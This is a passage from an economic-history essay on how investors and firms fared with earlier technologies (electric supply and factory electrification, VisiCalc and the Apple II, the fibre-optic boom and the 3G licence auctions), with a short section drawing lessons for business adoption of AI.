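Patient investors in local electricity supply also did well. The Liverpool Electric Supply Company started in 1883 with a nominal capital of £10,000 and ran its cables over rooftops, so it did not need permission to dig up the streets. It doubled its capital in 1887 and raised more each year until 1893 as demand grew, so its shareholders were in effect using staged financing. The city bought the company for £405,000 in 1896. Shareholders had invested about £269,000 and earned 9.3 per cent a year over the company's life. Kennedy and Delargy found an average return of 11.1 per cent a year, weighted by investment, on fourteen such companies that sold out to local authorities before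 1914. Three others were already in liquidation when the authorities bought them. Most of the successful companies started after 1888, when better equipment was available, so the average is a poor guide to what a typical investor of 1882 could have earned.

Historians have often blamed Britain's slow start on the Electric Lighting Act of August 1882, which allowed local authorities to buy out a private supplier after 21 years for the second-hand value of its equipment. Share prices don't fit this explanation well. They rose sharply in the spring, when the draft law allowed suppliers only seven years, and fell over the summer as Parliament lengthened the term. On the other hand, nobody was supplying electricity under the Act in 1884, and many new supply companies sold shares once Parliament moved to extend the term to 42 years. Kennedy and Delargy accept that the Act held back investment but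 give more weight to the crash.

Robert Hammond was one of Britain's most capable electrical engineers, but his company's shares fell from £12 in June 1882 to £3 at the end of the year. He still found customers, although they had become more cautious. By 1885, however, nobody would lend him money or buy new shares, and he closed the business. This is close to what Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf call financing risk. The crash also left Britain with few strong makers of electrical equipment when demand recovered.

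### Finding customers for the daytime

A station built for evening lighting is mostly idle during the day, but its owner still has to pay for the generators. Suppose a station runs at full output for four hours each evening. If the owner can sell the same output to daytime customers for another eight hours, the cost of the equipment per unit of electricity falls by two thirds. The extra sales mainly require more fuel and labour. The saving is smaller if the new customers also want power in the evening, because the station then needs more generators.

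Edison's company encouraged customers early on to use electric motors (Devine 1983, *From Shafts to Wires*). Frank Sprague, a former Edison employee, introduced the first reliable motors of more than one horsepower in 1885, and by late 1886, 250 of them were in use in American cities. Sprague then turned to transport. His electric street railway in Richmond, Virginia, opened in 1888 and became a model for other cities. In Ireland, William Siemens had already completed a six-mile electric railway powered by a river in 1883, but he died that November and his family moved its electrical engineering work to Berlin.

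Electrochemistry, which uses current to cause chemical reactions, gave power stations another kind of customer. Aluminium makers were among the first to buy power from the hydroelectric station that opened at Niagara Falls in 1895. They needed large amounts of current day and night, which suited a station whose main expense was its construction. According to Kennedy and Delargy's 2011 paper, most of the electrical industry's rapid growth from the mid-1880s onward came from industry and transport, not from the lighting its founders had planned for.

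People also misjudged who would benefit from motors. Wengenroth's *How They Won the Market* describes an early hope that electric drives would revive craft shops and small businesses, since motors could hardly compete with steam on the cost of energy. This hope was partly right. In the 1920s, small Japanese match factories survived foreign competition by using machines with small electric motors. But large factories in the United States also gained a great deal, for reasons that had little to do with cheaper energy.

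### From one large motor to one for each machine

In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long steel shafts that hung from the ceiling on every floor. Leather belts carried the motion from these line shafts to shorter shafts, and from there to the machines. All the shafts turned all day, even if only a few machines were in use, and a breakdown could stop a whole room or the whole factory. The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts.

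At first, many factory owners replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. In textile mills, one motor might drive more than a thousand looms. This could be useful where cheap water power was some distance away, because wires could carry the power to the mill. But friction in the shafts and belts wasted as much energy as before, and the machines stayed where they were.

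In the 1890s some manufacturers began to use group drive, in which several smaller motors each turned a short shaft for one group of machines. This let manufacturers shut down one department while another kept working. Devine reports that group drive typically cut coal use by 20 to 25 per cent compared with steam-driven shafts. But energy for the machines made up only about 0.5 to 3 per cent of the cost of a product, so a 25 per cent saving would lower total costs by at most 0.75 per cent.

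Unit drive gave each machine its own motor. This was expensive, because each motor had to be large enough for its machine's heaviest work, while a shared motor only had to handle the group's average load plus a safety margin. Total motor capacity was often five to seven times greater. But owners could remove the shafts and belts and arrange the machines in the order of the work, so workers spent less time moving materials. Overhead cranes could reach the whole floor. A broken motor stopped only one machine, and owners could add new departments without rehanging shafts. David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, add that factories could be lighter, single-storey buildings, since the walls no longer had to support heavy shafting.

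Francis Crocker, an engineering professor, said in 1901 that factories often produced 20 to 30 per cent more after switching to electric drive, with the same floor space, machinery and workers. He was summarising reports that manufacturers had given to engineering societies, and satisfied users were probably more likely to report their results. Even a 5 per cent gain would have been worth much more than the saving on coal.

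### Why it took forty years

The economist Paul David made this history famous in a 1990 article, *The Dynamo and the Computer*, when many economists were wondering why computers had done so little for productivity. David pointed out that in 1900, about two decades after Edison's lamp, electric motors still provided less than 5 per cent of the power for American factory machinery, and only 3 per cent of homes had electric light. The figures below, from Devine, show what happened next. Both productivity columns are indexed to 100 in 1879.

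| Year | Electric motors' share of capacity for driving machinery | Output per hour worked | Output per unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | about 25% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | 53% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 78% | 322 | 75 |

Between 1919 and 1929, output per hour rose by 72 per cent, compared with 12 per cent in the previous decade. Output per unit of capital rose by half after falling for forty years. David and Wright report that total factor productivity in manufacturing, which is output relative to labour and capital combined, grew by more than 5 per cent a year in the 1920s. It had grown by less than 1 per cent a year over the previous three decades.

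David attributed much of the delay to old factories that still worked. Suppose an existing plant costs 90 to run for each unit of output, while a new plant designed for electric motors costs 75 to run, plus 20 to cover its construction. The owner of the old plant has already paid for it, so keeping it costs 90 per unit and replacing it costs 95. A newcomer has to build a plant anyway and will choose the electric one at 95 over a new plant of the old type at 110. On this reasoning, electrification has to wait until old factories wear out or demand grows enough to justify new ones. A few older plants kept their line shafts until the 1960s.

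Electrification also required changes in machine tools and power supply. Toolmakers had designed their machines for belts, and in 1928 textbooks still described built-in motors as only a trend. Cheap power from utilities also arrived late. In 1909 factories generated the electricity for 64 per cent of their motor capacity themselves, but by 1919 they bought it for 57 per cent. Samuel Insull of Commonwealth Edison in Chicago had merged small utilities into a system large enough to make full use of the new steam turbines, which produced cheaper power on a larger scale. In 1905 Detroit's Edison company began lending motors to manufacturers and providing engineering and installation free of charge. Its sales manager, Sarah Sheridan, used engineers to sell customers a complete service that included help in becoming more productive.

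Electricity wasn't the only cause of the surge. After 1920, industrial wages were 50 to 70 per cent higher relative to prices than a decade earlier, partly because mass immigration from Europe had ended. David and Wright think employers responded by choosing workers more carefully and keeping them longer, which also raised productivity. But productivity growth sped up in 13 of 14 major industry groups, which suggests a cause common to most of manufacturing. The industries that electrified more also tended to make better use of their capital.

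Studies of local and factory records suggest that the gains from electricity did not always take forty years to arrive. Damron (2025), in *Gains from Factory Electrification*, uses records of individual manufacturers in North Carolina from 1905 to 1926 and finds that those that electrified raised their productivity and output relative to those that didn't. *Powering Up Productivity* compares industries and counties across the United States between 1890 and 1940, using their distance from early hydroelectric plants to isolate the effect of electricity. It finds that output per worker rose quickly, that the gains lasted, and that organisational changes soon followed electrification.

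These findings are compatible with slow national growth. If 5 per cent of factories electrify and each becomes 25 per cent more productive, average productivity rises by only about 1 per cent. The findings suggest that much of the delay came from the slow spread of electric power, and less from owners taking decades to learn how to use it after electrifying. Some manufacturers could therefore profit long before the benefits appeared in national statistics.

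### The productivity J-curve

The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson describe another reason a new technology may seem disappointing at first. Companies invest time and money in new procedures, training and reorganisation, but official statistics mostly do not count these investments as output.

Suppose 100 workers produce 100 units a year. The company then assigns 10 of them to plan a new way of working, and the other 90 produce 90 units. Measured productivity falls by 10 per cent, even though the planners are creating something valuable. When the new system is ready, the planners return to production and the 100 workers make 115 units. Measured productivity is now 28 per cent higher than during the planning year, but this exaggerates the improvement because the statistics never counted the planning as an investment. On a graph, the dip and later rise look like the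 letter J.

Electrification fits this account only in part. David and Wright list several explanations for an early slowdown, including resources diverted into new knowledge, old equipment and skills losing value, and faulty measurement. They see almost all of these in American electrification. Yet total factor productivity in American manufacturing grew by about 0.2 per cent a year between 1909 and 1919, rather than falling. The First World War may have delayed investment in new plants. Unmeasured spending may have lowered measured growth, but slow adoption would have had a similar effect.

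### What electricity suggests about AI

In *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT* (2023), Pethokoukis applied David's argument to AI, which was then widely visible but had not shown up in the productivity figures. He noted that productivity growth picked up in the 1990s, after David's article, making David look prescient. David was more careful, writing with Wright that the history of electricity was a reason not to be disappointed in computers too soon, but that it couldn't show whether or when productivity would surge.

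AI should spread faster than electric power did in one respect, because a company can use a language model on the computers and networks it already has. Unit drive required new motors and wiring and worked best in a new building. About 17 per cent of American firms used some form of AI by March 2026, according to the Census Bureau figures cited earlier, while electric motors made up less than 5 per cent of factory drive capacity 17 years after Edison opened his New York station. These figures measure different things, since a firm counts as an AI user even if it uses a chatbot for only one small task.

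Reorganisation may still be slow. A company that uses AI to write the same reports for the same managers is much like a mill owner who put a large motor where the steam engine had been. To gain more, it may have to change who does which job, or stop producing some of the reports. David and Wright argue that people have to rethink how they define and organise tasks, and that such changes are prone to delay.

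The length of the delay also differed between countries. Britain built most of its national grid between 1929 and 1933, and by the end of the 1930s its factories used electric power about as widely as American ones. Japan had borrowed the technology from abroad, yet by 1930 its factories had switched to electric power more fully than American ones. Both countries could copy methods that American manufacturers had spent decades working out. Companies that adopt AI later may likewise be able to copy earlier adopters. AI suppliers can also speed up adoption by helping customers reorganise, as Detroit Edison did when it sent engineers along with its motors.

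## The personal computer and the spreadsheet

Hobbyists bought the first personal computers in the mid-1970s, and manufacturers expected households to follow. Offices became the more valuable market, largely because independent developers wrote spreadsheets and word processors for the machines. Apple's early backers made more than a hundred times their money, although Apple had presented itself to investors as a maker of home computers. The people who wrote and sold VisiCalc, the first spreadsheet for a personal computer, earned well for a few years and then lost their customers to Lotus 1-2-3.

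### Who bought the machines before VisiCalc

The earliest customers, from 1975, built their computers from kits. They could solder and write their own programs, and many wanted a computer for its own sake. Ed Roberts, whose company MITS had started the industry, expected most business growth to come from stock-keeping and accounting. Mainframes, the large computers that organisations shared, already did those jobs for big companies. Bresnahan reports in his history of the industry that users of CP/M, an operating system that ran on many makers' machines, named statistics and economics research among their main uses.

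In the autumn of 1977, Apple wrote a *Preliminary Confidential Offering Memorandum* to sell shares privately. In it, Apple defined the personal computer market as non-business uses only, which excluded a machine that kept the stock and accounts of a one-owner hardware store. Apple planned to move from hobbyists to households, and it promised them better financial decisions, more leisure, protection from fire and theft, and less pollution. It admitted that most of the people it hoped to sell to by 1980 did not yet want to buy a computer, and that convincing an average customer had so far taken at least two hours of personal conversation.

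Apple's software plans included eleven entertainment programs, a cheque-book program, home finance, arithmetic lessons and a program called Kitchen. Apple classed only four titles as work, among them a mailing list and a telephone directory. In 1978 it also suggested that the computer could run the heating and switch on lights to make an empty house look occupied, but home control never became an important use of the personal computer. Bresnahan finds that games and educational programs sold straight away, while home finance took about another decade to reach a mass market.

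Apple told investors to expect revenue of more than $13 million in the 1978 financial year, but it took in $7.9 million. In 1977 Ken Olsen, the head of the computer maker DEC, had said that nobody would have a reason to want a computer at home. For the next few years, his view of the home market was more accurate than that of Apple and the other manufacturers. People usually quote him as someone who failed to foresee the personal computer, but the manufacturers had not foreseen its use in offices either.

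### What VisiCalc did

In 1978 Dan Bricklin, a business student at Harvard, thought of an "electronic blackboard" for budgets and forecasts. His finance professor thought customers already had what they needed, because companies could rent time on large computers with financial-planning programs. Users ran those programs by typing commands. For anything else, most managers had to learn a programming language such as BASIC or COBOL, according to EBSCO.

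Bricklin planned to write his program for a DEC minicomputer. Dan Fylstra, whose small company Personal Software published games and technical tools, lent him an Apple II and persuaded him to use it instead, as Fylstra (2004) recalls in *The Creation and Destruction of VisiCalc*. Bricklin and his friend Bob Frankston founded Software Arts to write the program, and Personal Software sold it.

A spreadsheet is a grid of cells. Each cell holds a label, a number or a formula that refers to other cells. When the user changes a number, the program recalculates every formula that depends on it. Suppose a shop expects sales of 10,000 in January, growing by 10 per cent a month. It pays 3,000 a month in rent and spends 60 per cent of its sales on materials. The owner then hears that materials will cost 65 per cent of sales, and changes that one cell.

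| | January | February | March | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 10,000 | 11,000 | 12,100 | 33,100 |
| Rent | 3,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 | 9,000 |
| Materials at 60% | 6,000 | 6,600 | 7,260 | 19,860 |
| Profit at 60% | 1,000 | 1,400 | 1,840 | 4,240 |
| Materials at 65% | 6,500 | 7,150 | 7,865 | 21,515 |
| Profit at 65% | 500 | 850 | 1,235 | 2,585 |

When the owner changes one figure in the spreadsheet, eight others change at once. On paper, the owner would have to erase and recalculate all eight, then do it again to test slower sales growth. The Apple II suited this work because a program could write directly to the memory that held the screen image, so new figures appeared immediately. Most CP/M computers sent text down a cable to a separate terminal, which was slower.

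Even Apple's chairman, Mike Markkula, misunderstood the program at first. Early in 1979 Personal Software began a demonstration for him with a spreadsheet that balanced a cheque book. Markkula thought it was a cheque-book program and pulled out one he had written himself. He soon saw the difference and became an enthusiastic supporter.

### Did VisiCalc sell computers?

Personal Software shipped the first copy of VisiCalc on 17 October 1979 for just under $100, according to History-Computer's *Key Points and Facts about VisiCalc*. The cheapest typical Apple II system cost $1,850. The monthly figures that Peter Jennings, Fylstra's business partner, gives in *VisiCalc 1979* add up to 7,633 copies by the end of March 1980. EBSCO's figure of more than 100,000 copies by late 1979 cannot be right, because the program ran only on the Apple II at first and Apple had sold only about 43,000 of those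 computers by the end of September.

Several people close to VisiCalc thought it was selling computers. Jennings visited Tandy, which made a competing computer, and saw Apples on the desks of managers who had bought them to run VisiCalc for budgeting. When he negotiated a version for IBM's personal computer, the IBM managers already knew how to use the program. Ben Rosen, an analyst at Morgan Stanley, called VisiCalc the "tail that may wag the personal computer dog". These accounts are good reason to believe that some people bought an Apple II for the spreadsheet, but they don't show how many did.

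Sales figures from Apple's December 1980 prospectus, which the US Securities and Exchange Commission released in 2018, suggest that the spreadsheet played a smaller role in the early years.

| Financial year to the end of September | Apple IIs sold |
|---|---|
| 1977 | 570 |
| 1978 | 7,600 |
| 1979 | 35,100 |
| 1980 | 78,100 |

Apple's unit sales more than quadrupled in fiscal 1979, which ended before VisiCalc went on sale, and roughly doubled the next year. Apple credited much of the 1979 growth to its floppy disk drive, which was much faster than cassette tape, and also mentioned programs and accessories from other firms.

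By a rough calculation, VisiCalc accounted for only a minority of Apple II sales at first. Apple earned 37 per cent of its fiscal 1980 revenue in the first half of that year, which suggests that it sold about 29,000 Apple IIs between October and March. Even if everyone who bought VisiCalc in those months also bought a computer, they would account for only about a quarter of the machines. The true share was probably lower because some buyers already owned an Apple II, although counting people who copied the program without paying would raise it. VisiCalc's largest growth came later, and Fylstra thinks his company's revenue nearly quintupled in 1981.

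Other programs mattered too. Personal Software sold more than 50,000 copies of Jennings's game Microchess, mostly through Tandy's shops, and Jennings calls both Microchess and VisiCalc killer applications. Bresnahan credits the word processor and the spreadsheet together with turning the personal computer into an office machine. A programmer wrote Electric Pencil, an early word processor, because he needed to print manuals for his other products. WordStar soon displaced it and sold widely on CP/M machines. Those machines had no early version of VisiCalc, so people must have had other reasons to buy them.

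The phrase "killer application" seems to date from the late 1980s, when VisiCalc was no longer sold, so people applied it to VisiCalc in hindsight. The idea is older, since Rosen's remark makes the same point. But the story that one program made the personal computer is incomplete, because VisiCalc probably did more to bring office workers to a machine that was already selling than to start its sales.

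### How hobbyists' machines revealed demand in offices

Bresnahan sees the personal computer as the second case of office computing growing out of a product made for other users. In the first case, scientists and the military paid for the early electronic computers because they needed fast calculation. IBM, which already sold mechanical data-processing equipment to businesses, learned from these machines what electronics could do. It combined that with its knowledge of its customers' paperwork and deliberately built the mainframe business.

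No early maker of personal computers knew office workers as well as IBM knew its corporate customers. The Apple II displayed only 40 characters on a line, which was fine for games but awkward for spreadsheets and letters. Its colour graphics appealed mainly to game writers, homes and schools. But hobbyists bought enough machines to keep several manufacturers in business, which gave other inventors something to build on. Fylstra believes that Bricklin had never used a personal computer until he saw the ones in Fylstra's apartment. Bricklin, who knew about budgets, and Apple, which knew about circuit boards, did not need to know each other's trade in advance. In Bresnahan's model of invention, the Apple II's launch had raised the chance that someone would find a valuable invention to pair with it.

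The manufacturers also let other companies develop products for their computers. Bresnahan argues that some manufacturers would have preferred closed systems but were too small to develop everything themselves. By late 1980, about 100 independent suppliers were writing programs for Apple's computers. Some of the industry's founders disliked the changes that followed, as sales to offices attracted IBM and led to more conventional business methods.

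Bresnahan and Yin (2010), in *Reallocating innovative resources around growth bottlenecks*, describe a related pattern in large-scale computing. Competitors found it almost impossible to challenge IBM directly for its corporate customers. They sold minicomputers and workstations to people whom IBM's mainframes served poorly, improved the machines in that market, and eventually competed for IBM's customers. A small or eccentric first market can therefore matter to an investor if it pays for improvements that a larger group will want. But the first market gives little indication of who that larger group will be. A survey of hobbyists in 1977 would have found plenty of interest in games and programming, and probably very little in quarterly budgets.

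### Lotus 1-2-3 and the IBM PC

When IBM launched its personal computer in 1981, VisiCalc was one of the few programs available. The IBM version earned far more than any other version of VisiCalc, but it had essentially the same features as the Apple original and could use only 64K of the machine's 256K of memory. Competitors such as Microsoft's Multiplan already had features that VisiCalc lacked.

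Mitch Kapor had been VisiCalc's product manager at Personal Software and had its lists of improvements customers wanted. He left and designed Lotus 1-2-3, which combined a spreadsheet with charts and a simple database. It came out in 1983 and used the IBM PC's larger memory. It could open VisiCalc files and used most of the same keystrokes, so customers could switch without starting again. Rosen, who had praised VisiCalc as an analyst, now ran a venture firm that put millions of dollars into Lotus. He had already seen customers pay for VisiCalc when he made the investment.

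Meanwhile, VisiCalc's owners were fighting each other. Personal Software, by then called VisiCorp, blamed Software Arts for neglecting improvements and spent more than $10 million on a graphical system of its own. VisiCorp sued in September 1983, Software Arts countersued, and they settled in 1984. Lotus bought Software Arts' assets in 1985 and stopped selling VisiCalc. Fylstra was a party to the dispute, so his account of who neglected what calls for some caution. He accepts part of the blame and thinks a merger of the two companies might have saved the product.

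### What the backers and the authors earned

Markkula provided Apple's first $250,000 in early 1977. Apple's prospectus records that he paid $91,000 for his shares that November, so much of his early support was probably credit. In January 1978 Apple raised $517,500 from private investors, including Arthur Rock and Venrock, the Rockefeller family's venture firm. Venrock bought more shares that September at three times the January price, after Apple had sold about 8,000 Apple IIs.

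Apple sold shares to the public on 12 December 1980 at $22 each. They closed at $29, which valued the company at $1.778 billion, according to the Computer History Museum's *What Happened on December 12th*. The values below use the $22 price and the shares each investor held shortly before the sale.

| Investor | Paid for shares | Value at $22 |
|---|---|---|
| Markkula | $91,000 | about $155 million |
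| Venrock | $500,000 | about $84 million |
| Rock | $60,000 | about $14 million |

These were paper gains, since Apple's main shareholders had agreed to limit their sales for nine months.

Don Valentine, the founder of Sequoia Capital, was less sure about Apple. In a 1977 memo he called a proposed investment of $600,000 for 10 per cent of the company a "very rich deal" with questionable management. Tom's Hardware's *Sequoia Capital shares founder's 1977 memo for investing in Apple* (2026) treats the $600,000 as Sequoia's stake, but the memo divides it among several investors. Lindzon's *Selling Early Is Not The Problem For Legends* reports second-hand that Sequoia invested about $200,000 and sold early for $6 million because one of the fund's investors needed cash for taxes. If that is right, the sale returned twice the size of the fund, which Sequoia Capital's *Our history* puts at $3 million.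 But shares bought in January 1978 had risen about 235-fold by the time Apple went public, compared with the thirtyfold gain in Lindzon's account.

Apple's backers could profit even if its forecast about the home was wrong, because any program that made the Apple II more useful could raise the value of their shares, whoever wrote it. By the end of 1980, Apple reported that people used its computers in business, education, science and engineering, and less often at home.

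Software Arts, which wrote VisiCalc, had a good contract that gave it 35.7 per cent of the publisher's sales, or about $1 million a month at the peak. Its share of what each customer spent was much smaller. In the product's later years, a shop paid the publisher, VisiCorp, $120 for a copy and sold it for $200, so Software Arts got about $43. A customer who also needed a computer might spend $2,000 or more on it. Software Arts' income depended on sales of new copies, and it dried up when buyers chose Lotus.

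Venrock and Rock had also put about $500,000 into Personal Software, so they owned part of both Apple and the publisher of its computer's best-known program. At Apple's IPO price, their Apple shares were worth nearly 200 times what they had put into the publisher. Personal Software was later renamed VisiCorp, and its owners eventually sold it off to several buyers.

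## Fibre-optic networks and 3G mobile licences

In the late 1990s, American telecoms companies laid far more long-distance optical fibre than their customers could use. In 2000, European mobile operators paid governments tens of billions of pounds and euros for licences to run third-generation (3G) networks. Both groups correctly expected people to send much more data, but they had borrowed heavily, and the income came too late or was too small to repay the debt.

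### The money behind the fibre boom

Optical fibre is a thin strand of glass that carries data as pulses of light. IEEE ComSoc's *Big tech spending on AI data centers and infrastructure* puts American spending on fibre networks at more than $100 billion between 1998 and 2000. *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications* (Couper, Hejkal and Wolman, 2003) dates the start of the boom to 1997 and attributes it to changes in technology and regulation, which made the industry's future very hard to forecast. The main regulatory change was the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which opened the American telephone business to more competition.

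Many of the builders were new companies without profits from another business. They sold shares, took bank loans and issued high-yield bonds, which pay more interest because the borrower is more likely to default. Early in the crash, InternetNews' *Railroad Shakeout A Precedent For Telecom Companies?* put the debts of all telecoms companies, not just those building fibre networks, at $650 billion. *Defaults and Returns on High Yield Bonds* (Altman and Bana, 2003) describes the credit quality of new high-yield bonds in 1996 to 1998 as lax.

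Global Crossing was one of the largest of the new builders. According to Lightwave's *Global Crossing accepts USD500m bid from Hutchison and ST Telemedia* (2002), it spent $7 billion on a network linking more than 200 cities in 27 countries, reached a peak stock market value of about $48 billion, and ran up debts of $12.4 billion. At an assumed interest rate of 9 per cent, it would have owed about $1.1 billion a year in interest.

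Fibre companies didn't have to guess which application would succeed, because a cable can carry any kind of data. Leaving that open was sensible, given the internet's history. The designers of its predecessor, the Arpanet, did not choose email as a necessary feature, but it became the network's killer application for two decades. Fibre companies did have to forecast total data traffic, and many relied on a figure that was badly wrong.

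### "Doubling every 100 days"

In April 1998, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *The Emerging Digital Economy* stated that internet traffic had been doubling every 100 days. It also reproduced Paul David's chart of the slow spread of electric power and argued that the digital revolution was happening much faster.

The report made the claim twice, with different sources. The introduction cited a December 1997 telephone interview with someone at J.D. Power, a market research firm, as TaoSecurity's *Words Matter* (2003) points out. A later chapter credited UUNET, one of the largest companies carrying long-distance internet traffic. In a 2010 message to NANOG, a mailing list for network engineers, the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko, who had worked at AT&T Labs during the boom, traced the second citation to a white paper by the software company Inktomi. The white paper attributed the claim to UUNET's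 Mike O'Dell. By May 2000, O'Dell was telling a conference that the capacity of UUNET's own network doubled every four months. That is a different claim, since one company can add capacity much faster than people add traffic to the whole internet.

Traffic did grow at about that rate for a short time. Odlyzko estimates in *Traffic Growth and Network Spending* that the main American internet links carried 16.3 terabytes in December 1994 and about 1,500 in December 1996, a 92-fold increase in two years, or a doubling every 112 days. From 1997, traffic doubled only about once a year. The table shows what each rate implies over three years, starting from his estimate of 2,500 to 4,000 terabytes for December 1997.

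| Growth rate | Growth in one year | Growth in three years | Terabytes in December 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 100 days | 12.6-fold | about 2,000-fold | 5 to 8 million |
| Doubling every year | 2-fold | 8-fold | 20,000 to 32,000 |
| Odlyzko's estimate of actual traffic | about 2-fold | 8- to 9-fold | 20,000 to 35,000 |

Most internet companies kept their traffic figures private, so Odlyzko had to rely partly on circumstantial evidence. One of his best sources was SWITCH, the Swiss academic network, which published its figures. Traffic on its link from the United States grew by 88 per cent a year between 1996 and early 2001, even though SWITCH increased the link's capacity by 165 per cent a year. This suggests that a lack of capacity did not limit growth. The consulting firm RHK estimated that overall traffic was tripling each year, but even that rate gives only 27-fold growth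 in three years.

Simple arithmetic could also have exposed the mistake. Odlyzko calculated in *Internet growth* that if traffic had doubled every three months from the end of 1994 to the end of 2000, it would have grown almost 17 million-fold. Each of 500 million users would then have been moving 1.5 million bits per second around the clock. Most people had modems that could carry at most 28,000 bits per second, and typically used them for less than an hour a day.

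Better figures were available during the boom. In October 1998 Coffman and Odlyzko's *The Size and Growth Rate of the Internet* reported that traffic was growing by about 100 per cent a year. Yet Reed Hundt, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, the American telecoms regulator, later wrote that data traffic was doubling every 90 days in 1999. In late 2000 James Crowe, the head of the fibre company Level 3, told financial analysts that traffic was doubling every three or four months and that the supply of American fibre could not possibly keep up.

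Odlyzko later asked network engineers what they had believed, and summarised their answers in NANOG's *off-topic*. Newcomers at small companies often took the claim seriously because their own traffic was exploding. Experienced engineers at large companies knew by the late 1990s that it was false, but they rarely said so in public. Some didn't want to criticise a colleague in front of outsiders, and the claim also helped people get money for new equipment. When Odlyzko told AT&T's internet division that traffic was only doubling each year, many people there seemed disappointed. AT&T's own traffic was growing fourfold, so the company was gaining market share. The belief that it was losing share had helped the division ask for more resources.

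### How the capacity of each fibre multiplied

While companies were laying more fibre, equipment makers were increasing how much each strand could carry. In wavelength-division multiplexing, lasers at one end send several colours of light down the same strand, each carrying its own stream of data, and equipment at the other end separates them. Companies can therefore add capacity by replacing the equipment at each end, without digging up the cable. Going from one colour at 2.5 gigabits per second to 25 colours at 10 gigabits per second each, for example, raises a strand's capacity 100-fold.

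In *What caused the telecom crash*, Odlyzko estimates that the length of long-distance fibre in the United States increased fivefold between the end of 1997 and the end of 2001, while the capacity of each fibre increased about 100-fold. Potential capacity therefore grew about 500-fold, while demand grew only about fourfold. Companies did not have to buy all the equipment needed to use that capacity at once, but anyone who needed more could get it cheaply from cables already in the ground.

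Demand grew so little partly because the internet was still a small part of the network. Odlyzko's figures for the end of 1997 give the internet 10 per cent of long-distance bandwidth, growing by 100 per cent a year. Private data lines had 45 per cent and grew by 40 per cent a year, while voice calls had the other 45 per cent and grew by 10 per cent. If those rates continued for four years, the total would be

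0.10 × 2⁴ + 0.45 × 1.4⁴ + 0.45 × 1.1⁴ = 4.0 times its original size.

If internet traffic had instead doubled every 100 days, as claimed, total demand would have grown about 2,500-fold in the same four years. Even a 500-fold increase in capacity would have been much too small, so the construction would have made sense.

In June 2001, only 5 per cent of the fibre in the ground was active, according to Deseret News' *Economy's slump idles 95% of fiber-optic lines*. This figure exaggerates the waste, because a company has good reason to lay spare fibre when it is already digging a trench. The lack of fast local connections to homes and businesses was a more serious problem. The Commerce Department had calculated in its report that a 3.5-minute video took 46 minutes to download over an ordinary modem, but 10 seconds over the fastest new telephone-line service. Long-distance fibre lacked the complementary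 innovation of fast local connections, because households with slow modems could use little of its capacity.

### Falling prices and unpaid debts

A company with a half-empty cable can carry another customer's data at almost no extra cost, so it may accept any price that brings in some cash. According to the Richmond Fed, one of the US central bank's regional banks, long-distance carriers cut prices and spent more on selling. They carried more traffic but did not earn enough to cover their operating costs and repay their network debt.

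Under this kind of competition, a company can forecast traffic correctly and still lose money. Suppose traffic doubles each year while the price of carrying each unit falls by 60 per cent. After three years, customers send eight times as much data at 6.4 per cent of the original price, so revenue has fallen by about half. Customers gain a great deal, but the owners have to repay the same debt from this smaller revenue.

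Odlyzko recalled on NANOG in 2023 that Global Crossing had based its original business plan on traffic doubling each year, which was about right. He had learned this while advising on lawsuits after the crash. The company planned to sell transatlantic capacity to newcomers that the established telephone companies would otherwise overcharge. It expected rivals to have trouble getting undersea fibre, cable-laying ships and permits, but many got them, encouraged by the belief that traffic was growing much faster. Odlyzko also blames the company's expansion into networks on land for its troubles.

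Global Crossing filed for bankruptcy on 28 January 2002, listing assets of $22.4 billion and debt of $12.4 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Global Crossing Purchase Effort Dies*. Two Asian companies had offered $750 million for 79 per cent of it, but the creditors rejected the offer. ST Telemedia, owned by the government of Singapore, eventually bought 61.5 per cent for $250 million, as Light Reading's *STT Grabs Hutch's GlobalX Stake* reports. That price valued all the new shares at about $407 million, less than 1 per cent of the company's peak value.

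Under the deal, creditors received $300 million in cash and $200 million in notes, according to CRN's *Bankrupt Global Crossing Being Sold For $250 Million*. If the remaining 38.5 per cent of the shares is valued at ST Telemedia's price, the package was worth about 5 cents per dollar of debt. The banks did better than other creditors. A dealer quoted in GlobalCapital's *Global Trades Up After Hutchison Bows-Out* expected them to recover roughly 23 cents on the dollar.

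WorldCom, which owned UUNET, defaulted later that year on about $30 billion of bonds. Altman and Bana estimate that bondholders recovered $12 to $14 of every $100, so they lost about $26 billion. WorldCom had inflated its earnings through fraud, but Altman and Bana think it went bankrupt because it lost its credibility and could no longer refinance its debts. An honest fibre company with good long-term prospects could fail in the same way if its loans fell due before the traffic arrived.

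These were the largest losses in a wider collapse. Altman and Bana count $96.9 billion of defaults on American and Canadian high-yield bonds in 2002, more than half of them in telecoms, where investors recovered about 16 per cent on average. In Europe, issuers defaulted on about 40 per cent of the high-yield bonds outstanding at the start of the year, and telecoms companies accounted for well over nine tenths of those defaults. Light Reading's *Chapter 11* (2003) counts 7 telecoms bankruptcies in 2000, 26 in 2001 and 33 in 2002.

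Most of the bankrupt companies stayed in business, and customers continued to use their networks. Other carriers bought assets from those that broke up. The internet company Cogent took over part of PSINet, and the telephone company IDT doubled its American capacity with assets from a failed carrier called Star. The new owners could profit while charging prices that had bankrupted the previous owners. If a network cost 100 to build and earns 5 a year after running costs, a builder that borrowed the full cost at 9 per cent can't pay the interest, but a buyer who pays 10 for the network earns 50 per cent a year on that price.

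### The 3G auctions

A mobile operator needs a licence to use part of the radio spectrum, and governments limit the number of licences because networks on the same frequencies interfere with each other. The British government sold five 3G licences in an auction that ended on 27 April 2000. It raised £22.5 billion, or about 2.5 per cent of Britain's gross national product, according to *The Biggest Auction Ever* by Binmore and Klemperer (2001), who helped design the auction. The German auction that August raised about €50.8 billion from six winners.

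Existing operators feared falling behind if they did not win a licence. The National Audit Office's *The auction of radio spectrum for the third generation of mobile telephones* attributes part of the high demand to bidders' determination to enter the first important European market to sell 3G spectrum. The price also depended heavily on how the government ran the sale. Klemperer (2002) recalls that analysts and officials were predicting more than €400 per inhabitant just days before the Italian and Swiss auctions. He calls those auctions fiascoes and blames mainly their poor design. Views about the value of 3G could not on their own explain why prices fell so far short of the predictions, although falling share prices in 2000 probably also made bidders more cautious.

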